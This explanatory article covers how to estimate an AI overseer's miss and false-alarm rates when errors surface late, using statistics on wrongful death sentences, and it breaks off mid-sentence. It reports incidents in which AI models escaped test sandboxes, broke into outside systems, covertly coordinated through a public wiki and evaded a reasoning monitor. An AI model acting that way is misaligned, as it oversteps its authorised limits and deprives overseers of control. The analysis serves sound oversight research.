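# Estimating an Overseer's Error Rate When Mistakes Surface Rarely and Late

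## What an overseer's error rate is and why known mistakes understate it

An overseer is a person, model or software pipeline that reviews an AI system's outputs or actions and passes or flags each one. One example is a developer who approves a coding agent's commands one at a time. Another is the classifier behind "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The classifier screens risky commands before they run and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user authorised. Anyone deciding how much freedom to give an AI system wants to know how often its overseer is wrong, and the obvious way to find out is to count the known mistakes.

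The count of known mistakes is too low, often by a large factor. A bad action that the overseer approved looks like any other approved action until something breaks or somebody checks, which may take months or never happen. Criminal courts have the same problem with wrongful convictions. Most of the known ones were discovered years after the verdict, and researchers have spent decades trying to estimate how many remain undiscovered. Their methods are useful here, but "error rate" can mean several different things, so it has to be defined first.

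### Two mistakes and four rates

Whether an item was in fact acceptable is the ground truth, as opposed to what the overseer decided about it. An overseer can go wrong by passing a bad item (a missed error) or by flagging an acceptable one (a false alarm). Suppose an AI system takes 200,000 actions in a year, of which 1,000 are bad, and the overseer sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
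|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 1,990 | 197,010 | 199,000 |
| Total | 2,790 | 197,210 | 200,000 |

Four rates come out of this table, depending on what goes in the denominator:

- The **miss rate** is missed errors divided by all bad items: 200/1,000, or 20%.
- The **false alarm rate** is false alarms divided by all acceptable items: 1,990/199,000, or 1%.
- The **error share among passed items** is missed errors divided by everything the overseer passed: 200/197,210, or about 0.1%.
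- The **error share among flagged items** is false alarms divided by everything the overseer flagged: 1,990/2,790, or about 71%.

All of these figures describe the same overseer in the same year. Overall accuracy is a worse guide than any of them. This overseer is wrong on 2,190 of 200,000 actions, about 1.1%, while an overseer that approved every action would be wrong on only 1,000, or 0.5%.

The miss rate and the false alarm rate are each calculated over one kind of item. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, defines its false alarm risk over safe outputs and its missed detection risk over unsafe ones. The two error shares mix both kinds, so they also depend on how common bad items are. If only 100 of the 200,000 actions were bad and the overseer kept its 20% miss rate and 1% false alarm rate, the error share among passed items would drop to about 0.01% and the share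 among flagged items would rise to 96%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two of the rates for a working overseer, a classifier that let through 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of benign ones. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The 17% comes from only 52 real dangerous actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Even if both figures were exact, a user could not calculate from them how many dangerous actions get through in a month, because that also depends on how often the agent attempts one.

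A miss rate also depends on the mix of bad items used to measure it. The same classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, but 17% of the real cases. A later version missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that the safety testing firm Apollo Research built to defeat it, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) warns against treating that number as the miss rate on real traffic.

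### What a count of known mistakes measures

If 22 of the 200 missed errors have surfaced by the end of the year, the company's records contain 822 bad actions, the 800 that the overseer caught and the 22 that it is known to have missed. The miss rate calculated from these records is 22/822, or 2.7%, while the true rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.

Discovery is the event by which a mistake becomes known and somebody confirms it. Write $M$ for the true number of missed errors, $K$ for the number known so far, and $q$ for the probability that a missed error has been discovered by the date of the count, averaged over all the missed errors. Then

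$$E[K] = M \times q$$

which in the example is 200 × 0.11 = 22. The company can see $K$. It cannot see $M$ or $q$, and $K$ alone cannot separate a few mistakes that people searched for thoroughly from a great many that hardly anyone looked for. With 800 bad actions caught, the same 22 known mistakes fit all of the following:

| Discovery probability so far | Missed errors implied | Miss rate implied |
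|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 44 | 5.2% |
| 11% | 200 | 20% |
| 2% | 1,100 | 58% |

So the naive 2.7% is really an estimate with an assumption inside it, namely that every mistake has already come out.

The naive miss rate is also unreliable for comparisons over time. If the company cut back its complaints desk and $q$ fell from 11% to 5%, it would expect to know of 10 mistakes instead of 22, and the naive miss rate would fall to 1.2% even if the overseer were no better. Hiring more investigators would raise the naive rate even if the overseer were no worse.

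$q$ is an average over mistakes with different chances of having surfaced. A mistake from January has had a year to surface, while one from late December has had a few days. An action that takes down a production database will be noticed sooner than one that quietly leaks credentials. Most methods for estimating an overseer's error rate either estimate $q$ or avoid needing it. Capture-recapture, for instance, infers $q$ from the overlap between separate searches, and a random audit replaces it with a checking probability that the auditor chooses.

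### Justice Scalia's 0.027%

In a well-known attempt to estimate an error rate from known mistakes, US Supreme Court Justice Scalia (2006) put the error rate of American felony convictions at 0.027% in *Kansas v. Marsh*. He was answering a dissent that cited exonerations as a reason for caution about the death penalty. An exoneration is an official finding that a convicted person is no longer legally guilty, and researchers use it as a proxy for innocence.

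Scalia took the figure from a newspaper article by Joshua Marquis, a district attorney in Oregon. Marquis began with 340 exonerations that a study had listed for 1989 to 2003. To be generous, he assumed the real number of innocent people was about ten times higher, used 4,000, and divided by the 15 million felony convictions in the same period.

Marquis in effect guessed that $q$ is 340 out of 4,000, or 8.5%. He offered no evidence for that value and applied the same value to every kind of felony.

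Samuel Gross, the law professor who led the study of the 340 cases, criticized both the numerator and the denominator of the 0.027% rate in *Souter Passant, Scalia Rampant* (Gross, 2006). Rape and murder accounted for 96% of the known exonerations but less than 2% of felony convictions. The denominator included all the other felony convictions, although hardly anyone had ever looked for mistakes among them. Exoneration took ten years on average, and most people convicted of burglary, assault or drug offences are out of prison long before that. Restricting the denominator to rape and murder raises the rate about 50-fold, from 0.027% to somewhat over 1%. The numerator also left out an unknown number of false convictions.

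Gross (2017), in *What We Think, What We Know and What We Think We Know*, compared the calculation to estimating steroid use in baseball by dividing the major-league players who got caught by everyone who plays the game, little league included. (His account there leaves out Marquis's tenfold allowance. The raw count over all felony convictions would have given about 0.002%.)

The objection about the denominator seems decisive, but it yields a rate only for rape and murder, not for crimes such as burglary or drug possession. Death sentences allow a more reliable estimate because lawyers and courts review them so many times. Gross found that 117 of the 7,529 people sentenced to death from 1973 through 2004 had been exonerated, or 1.6%, and that the rate was 2.4% among the half who had been on death row longest. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross,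 O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) later estimated that at least 4.1% were falsely convicted, after allowing for exonerations that had not had the chance to happen.

Scalia also argued that if the state had executed an innocent person in recent years, "we would not have to hunt for it", because opponents of the death penalty would publicize the name widely. In effect, he claimed that $q$ is close to 1 for wrongful executions. Gross replied with the case of Carlos DeLuna, whom Texas executed in 1989. It took until 2006 for reporters to publish evidence that another man had done the killing, and there is no generally available procedure for exonerating someone after an execution. If only official exonerations count as discoveries, $q$ for this group may be close to zero, and the absence of known cases is weak evidence that no innocent person was executed.

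Anyone reporting an error rate needs to say which decision it covers and how late a correction can come and still count as part of that decision. Scalia also held that exonerations show the system working, since courts and governors grant them. This argument has some merit, but it concerns the trial plus everything that comes after, not the trial alone. The same choice arises with AI overseers. Auto mode's fast first filter alone missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of benign ones. With the slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the filter flags, it missed 17% of the dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of the benign ones.

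### How ground truth falls short

Most mistakes go undiscovered, which can make a poor overseer look accurate or a good one look too quick to raise alarms. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models as checkers of AI-written clinical notes and measured their false alarms on 174 notes in which an earlier census had found no problem. The paper describes those notes as "clean only as far as the census's discovery reached". If a checker correctly flags an omission that the census overlooked, the flag is counted as a false alarm.

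People who count mistakes may miss even those that officials have confirmed. The National Registry of Exonerations, which collects known American cases since 1989, covered 873 exonerations in its first report in 2012. By October 2016, according to Gross, its staff had found another 428 that predated the report. The first count therefore included at most about two thirds of the exonerations that had occurred by then, and a smaller share of all false convictions.

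Delay is a separate problem, because a mistake counts as a success until it surfaces. Gross and colleagues report that 143 people sentenced to death were exonerated an average of 10.1 years after conviction, with a range of 1 to 33 years. People exonerated in 2024 had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report*.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) collected 36 public incidents of AI failure and found a median detection time of 2 hours for the four infrastructure failures and 30 days for the five in which the evaluation itself had failed. In 19 of the 36 incidents, no monitoring alert fired, and people learned of the problem from an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Both groups are tiny. Any such collection also includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so the typical delay for all failures is presumably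 longer.

Some mistakes are also more likely to come out than others. By Gross's rough estimate, death sentences end in exoneration at about 210 times the rate of robbery convictions. Capital trials may well be more error-prone, but he doubts that this could explain even a tenfold gap, and he attributes most of the difference to how hard people look for mistakes.

The number of known mistakes depends on how thoroughly people look for them. In Harris County, Texas, 133 people who had pleaded guilty to drug possession were exonerated between the start of 2014 and October 2016, because the county's crime laboratory tested the seized material even after the plea and found no illegal drugs. Few laboratories do that, and a county with just as many false pleas but no later testing would have no such exonerations on record.

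Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions were collected in a similar way. They came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test set excludes actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier also tends to miss the actions that people overlook, its true miss rate is above 17%. This seems plausible, but it can't be determined from the data.

Finally, the later judgment can be wrong, or at least open to dispute. Gross and colleagues accept that some exonerated defendants are guilty, though they expect few. Scalia named examples, including Jay Smith of Pennsylvania. The courts barred Smith's retrial for three murders because of prosecutorial misconduct, and a federal appeals court later said it was still convinced he was guilty.

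With AI outputs, the standard of review can matter more than anything the overseer does. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in notes by three commercial AI scribes, found that changing only the review standard moved the share of notes flagged from 28% to 97%.

False discoveries increase the expected count by the number of acceptable passed items times the chance that someone wrongly declares any given one a mistake. Even a very small chance can inflate the count substantially. If a later review checked every passed action in the running example and wrongly condemned one acceptable action in 10,000, it would report about 20 mistakes that never occurred, nearly as many as the 22 real ones.

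### Convictions are flags, and the feared mistake is an acquittal

No published study appears to have applied exoneration statistics to AI oversight, so comparing overseers to courts is an analogy based on shared arithmetic, and it is easy to get backwards. A conviction corresponds to a flag. The wrongful conviction rate is the share of convicted people who are innocent, so it corresponds to the share of flags that are wrong, which is 71% in the running example. The 1% false alarm rate corresponds to the share of innocent defendants whom courts convict, which can't be calculated from exoneration data without a count of the innocent people who stood trial.

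People most fear that an AI overseer will approve a bad action. The legal counterpart is a wrongful acquittal, and exonerations provide no evidence about those. An innocent prisoner has every reason to keep contesting the verdict, but a guilty person who was acquitted has no reason to reopen the case, and in the United States the rule against double jeopardy generally prevents a second trial anyway. Similarly, a user whose harmless command is blocked will often notice at once, but there may be no one to complain about a harmful command that was approved. Discovery probabilities from the courts therefore cannot be applied to an AI system.

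The structure does carry over. In both settings a small number of mistakes hide in a large pile of decisions that all look alike, and some of them surface late. A method that estimates the innocent share of convictions will, if applied to the decisions an overseer passed, estimate the error share among passed items. Call that share $s$, the number of passed items $P$ and the number of bad items caught $C$. The miss rate is then

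$$\frac{sP}{sP + C}$$

With $s$ at 0.1014%, $P$ at 197,210 and $C$ at 800, this gives 200/1,000, the same 20% as before. An $s$ of 0.2% would give 33%, so the error share has to be estimated quite precisely even though both values look negligible. Someone also has to check $C$ by going through the 2,790 flags and establishing that 800 of them were right.

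## Recording how and when mistakes come to light

To estimate $q$, the probability that a missed error has surfaced by now, an analyst has to know when the overseer made each mistake, when and how somebody found it, and which decisions nobody has checked. These details are often impossible to reconstruct a year later, though they are easy to record at the time.

There is no agreed form for such a record. In September 2026 OpenAI said that no clear standard existed for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, in a statement that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A year earlier, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, had recommended what incident reports should contain and what developers should keep for investigators, such as activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used. Wu (2026),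 in *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of failures in one AI assistant, adds how long each failure went unnoticed and who finally noticed it. Estimating an error rate takes a few more fields:

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Date of the overseer's decision | Recent decisions look safer than old ones, because their mistakes have had less time to surface |
| Dates of first notice, confirmation and publication | Delays come out too short or too long |
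| Who found the mistake, and what made them look | The results of one big search look like a steady trickle |
| What each search covered, including searches that found nothing | Decisions that nobody checked count as correct |
| Whether the overseer ran on the item, and in which version | The overseer takes the blame for items it never saw, or for an older version's mistakes |
| How long the logs last | Mistakes older than the logs look like mistakes that never happened |

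The record also needs to include the decisions that nobody has found fault with, at least as monthly totals for each version of the overseer, because calculating an error rate requires the total number of decisions.

AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 that show how much these fields matter. The disclosures give dates, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because most of the incidents happened in tests or training rather than during customer use, and in several cases no overseer was watching.

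### One mistake, several discovery dates

In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Models had first reached the internet without permission in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published alongside it give these dates:

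| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Models reach the internet by an unapproved route, and an internal team sees some of this | 0 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop | 32 |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident | 40 |
| 19 July | A further alert sets off a wider investigation | 54 |
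| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face | 55 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | 56 |

The delay ranges from zero to eight weeks, depending on which row counts as the discovery. Somebody at OpenAI knew in May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand what the models had been doing. 19 or 20 July seems the best choice for the discovery date, because a discovery also requires confirmation.

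The starting date also depends on what is being measured. The delay is about three weeks if we count from the on-call staff's decision on 27 June, but eight or nine days if we count from 11 July to measure how long OpenAI overlooked the break-in itself. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were behind it. I don't expect one rule to suit every purpose, so the record should keep all the dates, and the analyst should pick a rule before calculating any delays.

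A second episode has even messier dates. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, and used it as a message board. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, they started posting on 24 May, and a moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. The timeline shows that the edits surged on 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry in early July. Reuters reported that outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for this kind of behaviour.

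The moderator saw the edits after nine days, and the people who recognised them as the work of AI agents arrived three months after the start. It is less clear when OpenAI knew. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the wiki. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If so, the company found out around 22 June, two months before the outsiders did. But the researchers inferred this from web traffic, and Engadget, citing Reuters, says only that the company had known for weeks.

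Public incident databases can add their own errors. The OECD's incident monitor, which has AI-generated summaries, holds at least two entries for the wiki episode. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts the start in May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. Calculating the delay from the first entry would give more than three years instead of three months, and counting entries would count the episode twice.

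Outsiders often have only the date of disclosure, which gives an upper limit on the discovery delay. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September 2026, the earliest from the previous October. The earliest therefore took at most about eleven months to discover, and possibly much less. A month later the company disclosed another four. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two new incidents as critical but did not "discover or disclose" them until months afterwards. That phrase combines the delay before discovery with the delay between discovery and disclosure, and only the delay before discovery bears on $q$.

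In September OpenAI also promised to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. This should shorten the time between incident and disclosure even if the company gets no faster at noticing incidents. Comparing disclosure dates from before and after the change would therefore make its monitoring look better than it is.

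### What people searched, and why they looked

Anthropic started reviewing its own security tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. Members of Congress pointed out in a letter to the company that this incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

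That first review covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts (logs of what the model wrote and did) from other runs with internet access. Staff came across the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which raised the longest known delay from about three months to about seven.

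Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is some evidence about how many remain undiscovered, though the scan's designers already knew about the four.

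Recording only "four incidents found" would be of little use for estimation. The analyst also needs to know that the first stage would have dropped any incident that left no sign of internet access, and that the published result does not cover milder incidents. The record should also show whether it counts incidents or test runs. The three incidents from July were made up of six test runs, four of which hit the same organisation, so anyone dividing by 141,006 runs should use six as the numerator.

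In the running example, accounting for coverage can change the estimate tenfold. Suppose all 22 known mistakes came from a search of one department's work, which made up 20,000 of the 197,210 actions the overseer passed. Dividing by all the passed actions gives an error share of 0.011%. Dividing by the 20,000 searched actions gives 0.11%, close to the true 0.10%, provided the search caught nearly everything and the department is typical. If nobody recorded what the search covered, only the first calculation is possible, and it has the same flaw as Scalia's denominator.

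Limited searches can also give false reassurance. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but the review covered only about the week of the breach, according to Fortune. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity would not have belonged in a report on Hugging Face. That may be reasonable, but it means readers could not treat the absence of other incidents from those reports as evidence that nothing else had happened.

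Confirmation needs its own entry because the count can depend heavily on who has to confirm a mistake. Volunteers said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Nobody had independently confirmed much of it, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The count is therefore at least 14 if the volunteers' word is enough, but 1 if OpenAI has to acknowledge the activity. One researcher told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there," so both figures may be far too low.

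Later evidence can also change a verdict. In July Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure in the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had shown misaligned behaviour, namely biased reasoning and recklessness. This change would have raised the count of missed errors from none to several for an overseer meant to flag misaligned behaviour. The record should keep both verdicts with their dates.

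Once logs are deleted, nobody can search them for mistakes. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 180 days, no transcripts from January would have been left by August, and the fourth incident would probably have stayed unknown. The longest known delay would still be about three months, and an analyst who didn't know about the deletion might conclude that mistakes surface within three months or not at all.

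### Whether the overseer was running

Some of the bad items that get through never reach the overseer. OpenAI's monitors read the models' written reasoning during many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but they did not run on the tests behind the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke in. Similarly, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

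Suppose that 80 of the 200 missed errors in the running example happened during weeks when the overseer was accidentally switched off. On the items it judged, the overseer caught 800 bad actions and missed 120, a miss rate of 120/920, or 13%. Including the weeks it was off, the miss rate is still 20%. The 13% is relevant to deciding whether to buy a better overseer, and the 20% to deciding how much freedom to give the AI system. Without a log of when the overseer ran, an evaluator who knew about every mistake could still calculate only the 20%.

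An overseer can also appear to be running when it isn't. Wu describes 67 automated checks that always passed for months because they ran an empty piece of code. In another case, the operating system silently blocked several diagnostic tools, and the system recorded their empty output as normal. This went on for weeks during the investigation of a 60-day backup failure. A useful log has separate entries for "checked and found nothing" and "could not check".

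Many overseers have more than one stage, and it helps to store the decision made at each. On 27 June OpenAI's security tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for too long. If the record holds only the final outcome, both cases look like misses by the software.

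The version matters because overseers change faster than mistakes come to light. Suppose the company in the running example replaced its overseer on 1 October. At the end of the year, the old version has 20 known mistakes in about 148,000 passed actions and the new one has 2 in about 49,000. The new version's known error rate is about a third of the old one's, but its mistakes have had at most three months to surface. A fairer comparison takes the old version's decisions from July to September and counts only the mistakes that had surfaced by 30 September. If that also comes to 2 in 49,000, there is no sign of improvement, assuming that people looked equally hard for mistakes in both periods. This comparison requires the version, decision date and discovery date of every known mistake.

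Stored transcripts also let a company replay old incidents through a new overseer. Anthropic replayed its first three incidents and found that the auto mode classifiers would have blocked two of them. New monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the incident that Anthropic considers the most worrying, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Three incidents are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but a replay can reveal a weakness in the new overseer that the original record could not.

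### Failures that set off no alarm

If monitoring alerts revealed most failures promptly, many of these fields would hardly matter. Two studies from 2026 suggest that they often don't.

Wu examined a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and one human operator. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures during which every automated indicator looked normal. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In roughly 70% of cases, a person discovered the failure by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow.

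The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none of these failures, partly because a failure that a test had caught would not have entered the collection. More informatively, Wu checked whether the automated audit already in place could have caught the first 15 incidents. It could have fully caught none of them and would have given partial warning of two. Twelve of the 15 were failures of a kind that the audit did not cover at all.

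If 70% is about right, about 15 of the 22 discoveries depended on one person's reading habits. Wu accepts that this operator may be unusually attentive and that the share may not apply elsewhere. The operator and an AI collaborator also classified the incidents with no independent check. Because the assistant had been running for only about three months, the study could not have found a delay of a year.

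For the 36 public incidents in *Evaluation Blindness*, which come from many organisations, the full breakdown by kind of failure is as follows:

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share with no alert | Median hours to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0% | 2 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 40% | 48 |
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 62% | 72 |
| Model drift | 4 | 50% | 120 |
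| Evaluation | 5 | 100% | 720 |
| All | 36 | 53% | 72 |

The order is plausible, because people notice at once when a server stops responding, while a faulty evaluation produces numbers that look fine. The figures are less reliable. The paper defines evaluation failures as silent, so the 100% is true by definition. It also defines "silent" incidents as those that surface only after weeks or months, which doesn't fit its medians. If 8 of the 13 safety incidents had taken weeks, their median could not be three days. It seems safer to read "silent" as "no alert fired" and to treat the times as rough. A second engineer agreed with the author on the kind of failure in all 20 incidents that they both labelled, but that check did not cover the detection times.

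Like any collection of known failures, both studies leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet. Wu points out that this hides the longest delays, a form of statistical censoring. It can also make the medians in the table misleading, because if more than half of all failures never surface, the median delay for all failures is infinite.

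## Estimating wrongful death sentences from the dates of exonerations

An analyst who knows the date of every decision and of the discovery of every known mistake can correct for mistakes that have not had time to surface. Gross and colleagues did this for American death sentences. By the end of 2004, 1.6% of the people sentenced had been exonerated. After the correction, they estimated that at least 4.1% had been wrongly sentenced.

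### Why death sentences

The method needs a group of decisions that people check thoroughly enough for most mistakes to come out eventually. Ordinary felony convictions don't qualify, because about 95% of them rest on guilty pleas in routine hearings, few are ever reviewed, and most convicted people never have a lawyer again.

Death sentences almost always follow a jury trial, and courts review nearly all of them repeatedly. Prisoners on death row usually have lawyers for as long as they stay there. Lawyers have more reason to pursue an innocence claim when their client faces execution, and judges and governors have more reason to grant it. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences but accounted for about 12% of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012.

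However, this scrutiny usually stops after a few years. Most people leave death row because a court or governor reduces their sentence to life in prison. Lawyers and innocence projects then focus on prisoners who still face execution. An innocent man who leaves death row after five years has had only five years of intensive review, and dividing exonerations by death sentences does not account for this.

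### Exonerations under threat of execution

The researchers combined two sources. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Department of Justice, tracks everyone on death row, and its records covered 7,482 people sentenced from January 1973 to December 2004. The Death Penalty Information Center, which keeps a list of death row exonerations, supplied 117 cases from the same group. At the end of 2004 the 7,482 people were in the following situations:

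| Status | People | Share | Average years on death row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% | 10.5 |
| Off death row but not exonerated | 2,675 | 35.8% | 5.4 |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% | 10.7 |
| Died on death row of other causes | 298 | 4.0% | 7.7 |
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% | 6.7 |

Gross and colleagues then had to decide which exonerations had benefited from the extra scrutiny. They counted an exoneration as "under threat of execution" if the proceedings that led to it began while the person was on death row, or while prosecutors were still seeking or considering a new death sentence.

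Ronald Williamson, for example, received a death sentence in Oklahoma in 1988 and won a new trial in 1997 because his lawyer had represented him badly. DNA testing cleared him in 1999, before the new trial, which could have ended in another death sentence. His exoneration therefore counts as under threat. John Thompson's does too, although a Louisiana court had reduced his sentence to life two years before his acquittal in 2003. He had asked for a new trial while on death row and won one on appeal after the court refused.

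By this definition, 107 of the 117 exonerations happened under threat and 10 did not. The researchers dated the 107 by the day the person left death row, the last day an exoneration could begin and still count as under threat. This rule makes the contrast between the groups sharper than a count by final release date would, because it moves cases like Thompson's into the "under threat" group. It still seems right, because the work that led to Thompson's release started while he faced execution.

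People who had left death row without exoneration made up more than a third of the total, yet only 10 exonerations came from those no longer under threat. The researchers compared the two groups' hazards of exoneration, meaning the chance that someone not yet exonerated will be exonerated in the next short period. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates the ratio of the hazards by comparing people at the same number of years after conviction. The hazard for people no longer under threat was about one eighth of the hazard for those still under threat (ratio 0.131, 95% interval 0.064 to 0.266).

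A low hazard could also mean that few of the people who left death row were innocent, but Gross and colleagues think this group contains a higher proportion of innocent people than average. If so, the ratio understates the drop in scrutiny.

### Censoring and the Kaplan-Meier estimator

Censoring means that observation of a decision ends before any mistake in it comes to light. In this study, it affects people who had only recently arrived on death row when the study ended, and people who had left it through execution, another cause of death or a reduced sentence. Any of them might have been exonerated while under threat of execution if they had stayed longer.

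The Kaplan-Meier estimator deals with censoring by dividing the time since the decision into short intervals and using only the cases still under observation in each one. If $n_i$ cases are under scrutiny at the start of interval $i$ and $d_i$ mistakes surface during it, the estimated share of decisions whose mistakes would surface by time $t$ under continued scrutiny is

$$F(t) = 1 - \prod_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

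Each fraction $d_i/n_i$ estimates the chance of discovery in that interval for a case with no discovery so far.

Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 decisions and finds 10 of them wrong in the first year. Another 500 then leave scrutiny, and nobody looks at them again. In the second year, the organisation finds 5 mistakes among the remaining 490. The estimate is

$$F(2) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{1000}\right)\left(1 - \frac{5}{490}\right) = 1 - 0.990 \times 0.9898 \approx 2.0\%$$

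The raw share is 15 out of 1,000, or 1.5%. The estimate is higher because the estimator in effect also applies the second-year discovery rate of 5 in 490 to the 500 decisions that left. This adds about 5 mistakes that nobody found, for a total of about 20.

This is valid only if the 500 were as likely to contain such mistakes as the 490 that stayed, a condition called independent censoring. If the organisation dropped the 500 because they were obviously sound, they might contain no mistakes, and 1.5% would be right. If it dropped them because they were doubtful and nobody wanted to reopen them, they might contain 15 mistakes that a second year of scrutiny would have exposed, and the right figure would be 3.0%. The dates are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which one is true.

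The vocabulary comes from medicine, where the event is usually death and "survival" means staying alive. The event in this study is exoneration, so someone "survives" by remaining in prison.

### 4.1% after 21.4 years

The Kaplan-Meier estimator, applied to the death sentences, gives a 4.1% chance (95% interval 2.8% to 5.2%) that someone who stays under threat of execution for 21.4 years will be exonerated within that time. The closely related Fleming-Harrington estimator gives a nearly identical result.

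The averages in the table above allow a rough check of the Kaplan-Meier figure. Multiplying the number of people in each row by their average years gives about 64,000 person-years on death row, with 107 exonerations under threat, or about one for every 600 person-years. At that constant rate, someone who stayed on death row for 21.4 years would have a 3.5% chance of exoneration. The Kaplan-Meier figure is somewhat higher because exonerations were more frequent in the later years, relative to the number of people still there.

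If 4.1% of the 7,482 people were innocent, there were about 307 innocent people, of whom 117 had been cleared by the end of 2004. The discovery probability $q$ would then be about 38%, even for the most heavily reviewed convictions in the country. Nearly 8,500 people had been sentenced to death between 1973 and the study's publication, and the Death Penalty Information Center quoted Gross as saying that more than 200 innocent people were among those not exonerated. He said most of them had been resentenced to life in prison "and then forgotten".

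The later part of the estimate is based on few people, because only those sentenced before about August 1983 could have spent 21.4 years on death row by the end of 2004. Just 216 people had stayed longer than that. The calculation therefore combines the early years of sentences from the whole period with the later years of sentences from the 1970s and early 1980s. If trials became more accurate in the 1990s, 4.1% would be too high for the more recent sentences.

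### Does leaving death row depend on innocence?

Independent censoring is plausible for people who had recently arrived on death row and for those who died there of suicide or natural causes. Gross and colleagues doubt that it holds for people who were executed or had their sentences reduced, and they expect these two groups to bias the estimate in opposite directions.

Courts and lawyers probably examine a case more carefully as the execution date approaches, so executed people are less likely to be innocent than those who remain on death row. This makes the Kaplan-Meier estimate too high. But judges and governors who doubt a prisoner's guilt may reverse the sentence on procedural grounds or commute it to life, without declaring the person innocent. People with reduced sentences would then be more likely to be innocent than those who remain on death row, which makes the estimate too low.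 Nearly three times as many people had left death row through resentencing as through execution, so the researchers expect the error from resentencing to be larger.

To test this, they used a competing-risks calculation, which estimates the chance of each way of leaving death row while allowing for the possibility that another comes first. Within 21.4 years of conviction, the chances were:

| Way of leaving death row | Chance | 95% interval |
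|---|---|---|
| Exoneration under threat | 2.2% | 1.7% to 2.7% |
| Execution | 23.8% | 22.3% to 25.3% |
| Resentencing | 48.3% | 46.7% to 50.0% |

The 2.2% estimate adjusts for people recently sentenced to death, but not for innocent people whose sentences were reduced or carried out. It is close to the result of a simpler count, in which 2.3% of the death sentences from 1973 to 1989 had ended in exoneration by the end of 2004.

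The difference between 2.2% and 4.1% is made up entirely of exonerations that did not happen. Of the people sentenced to death, 72.1% were executed or resentenced, so using the Kaplan-Meier estimate amounts to assuming that about 2.6% of that group would have been exonerated if they had stayed under a death sentence.

Gross and colleagues replaced this single rate with two explicit assumptions. They assumed that none of the executed people would have won exoneration, and that resentenced people would have had twice the 2.2% chance:

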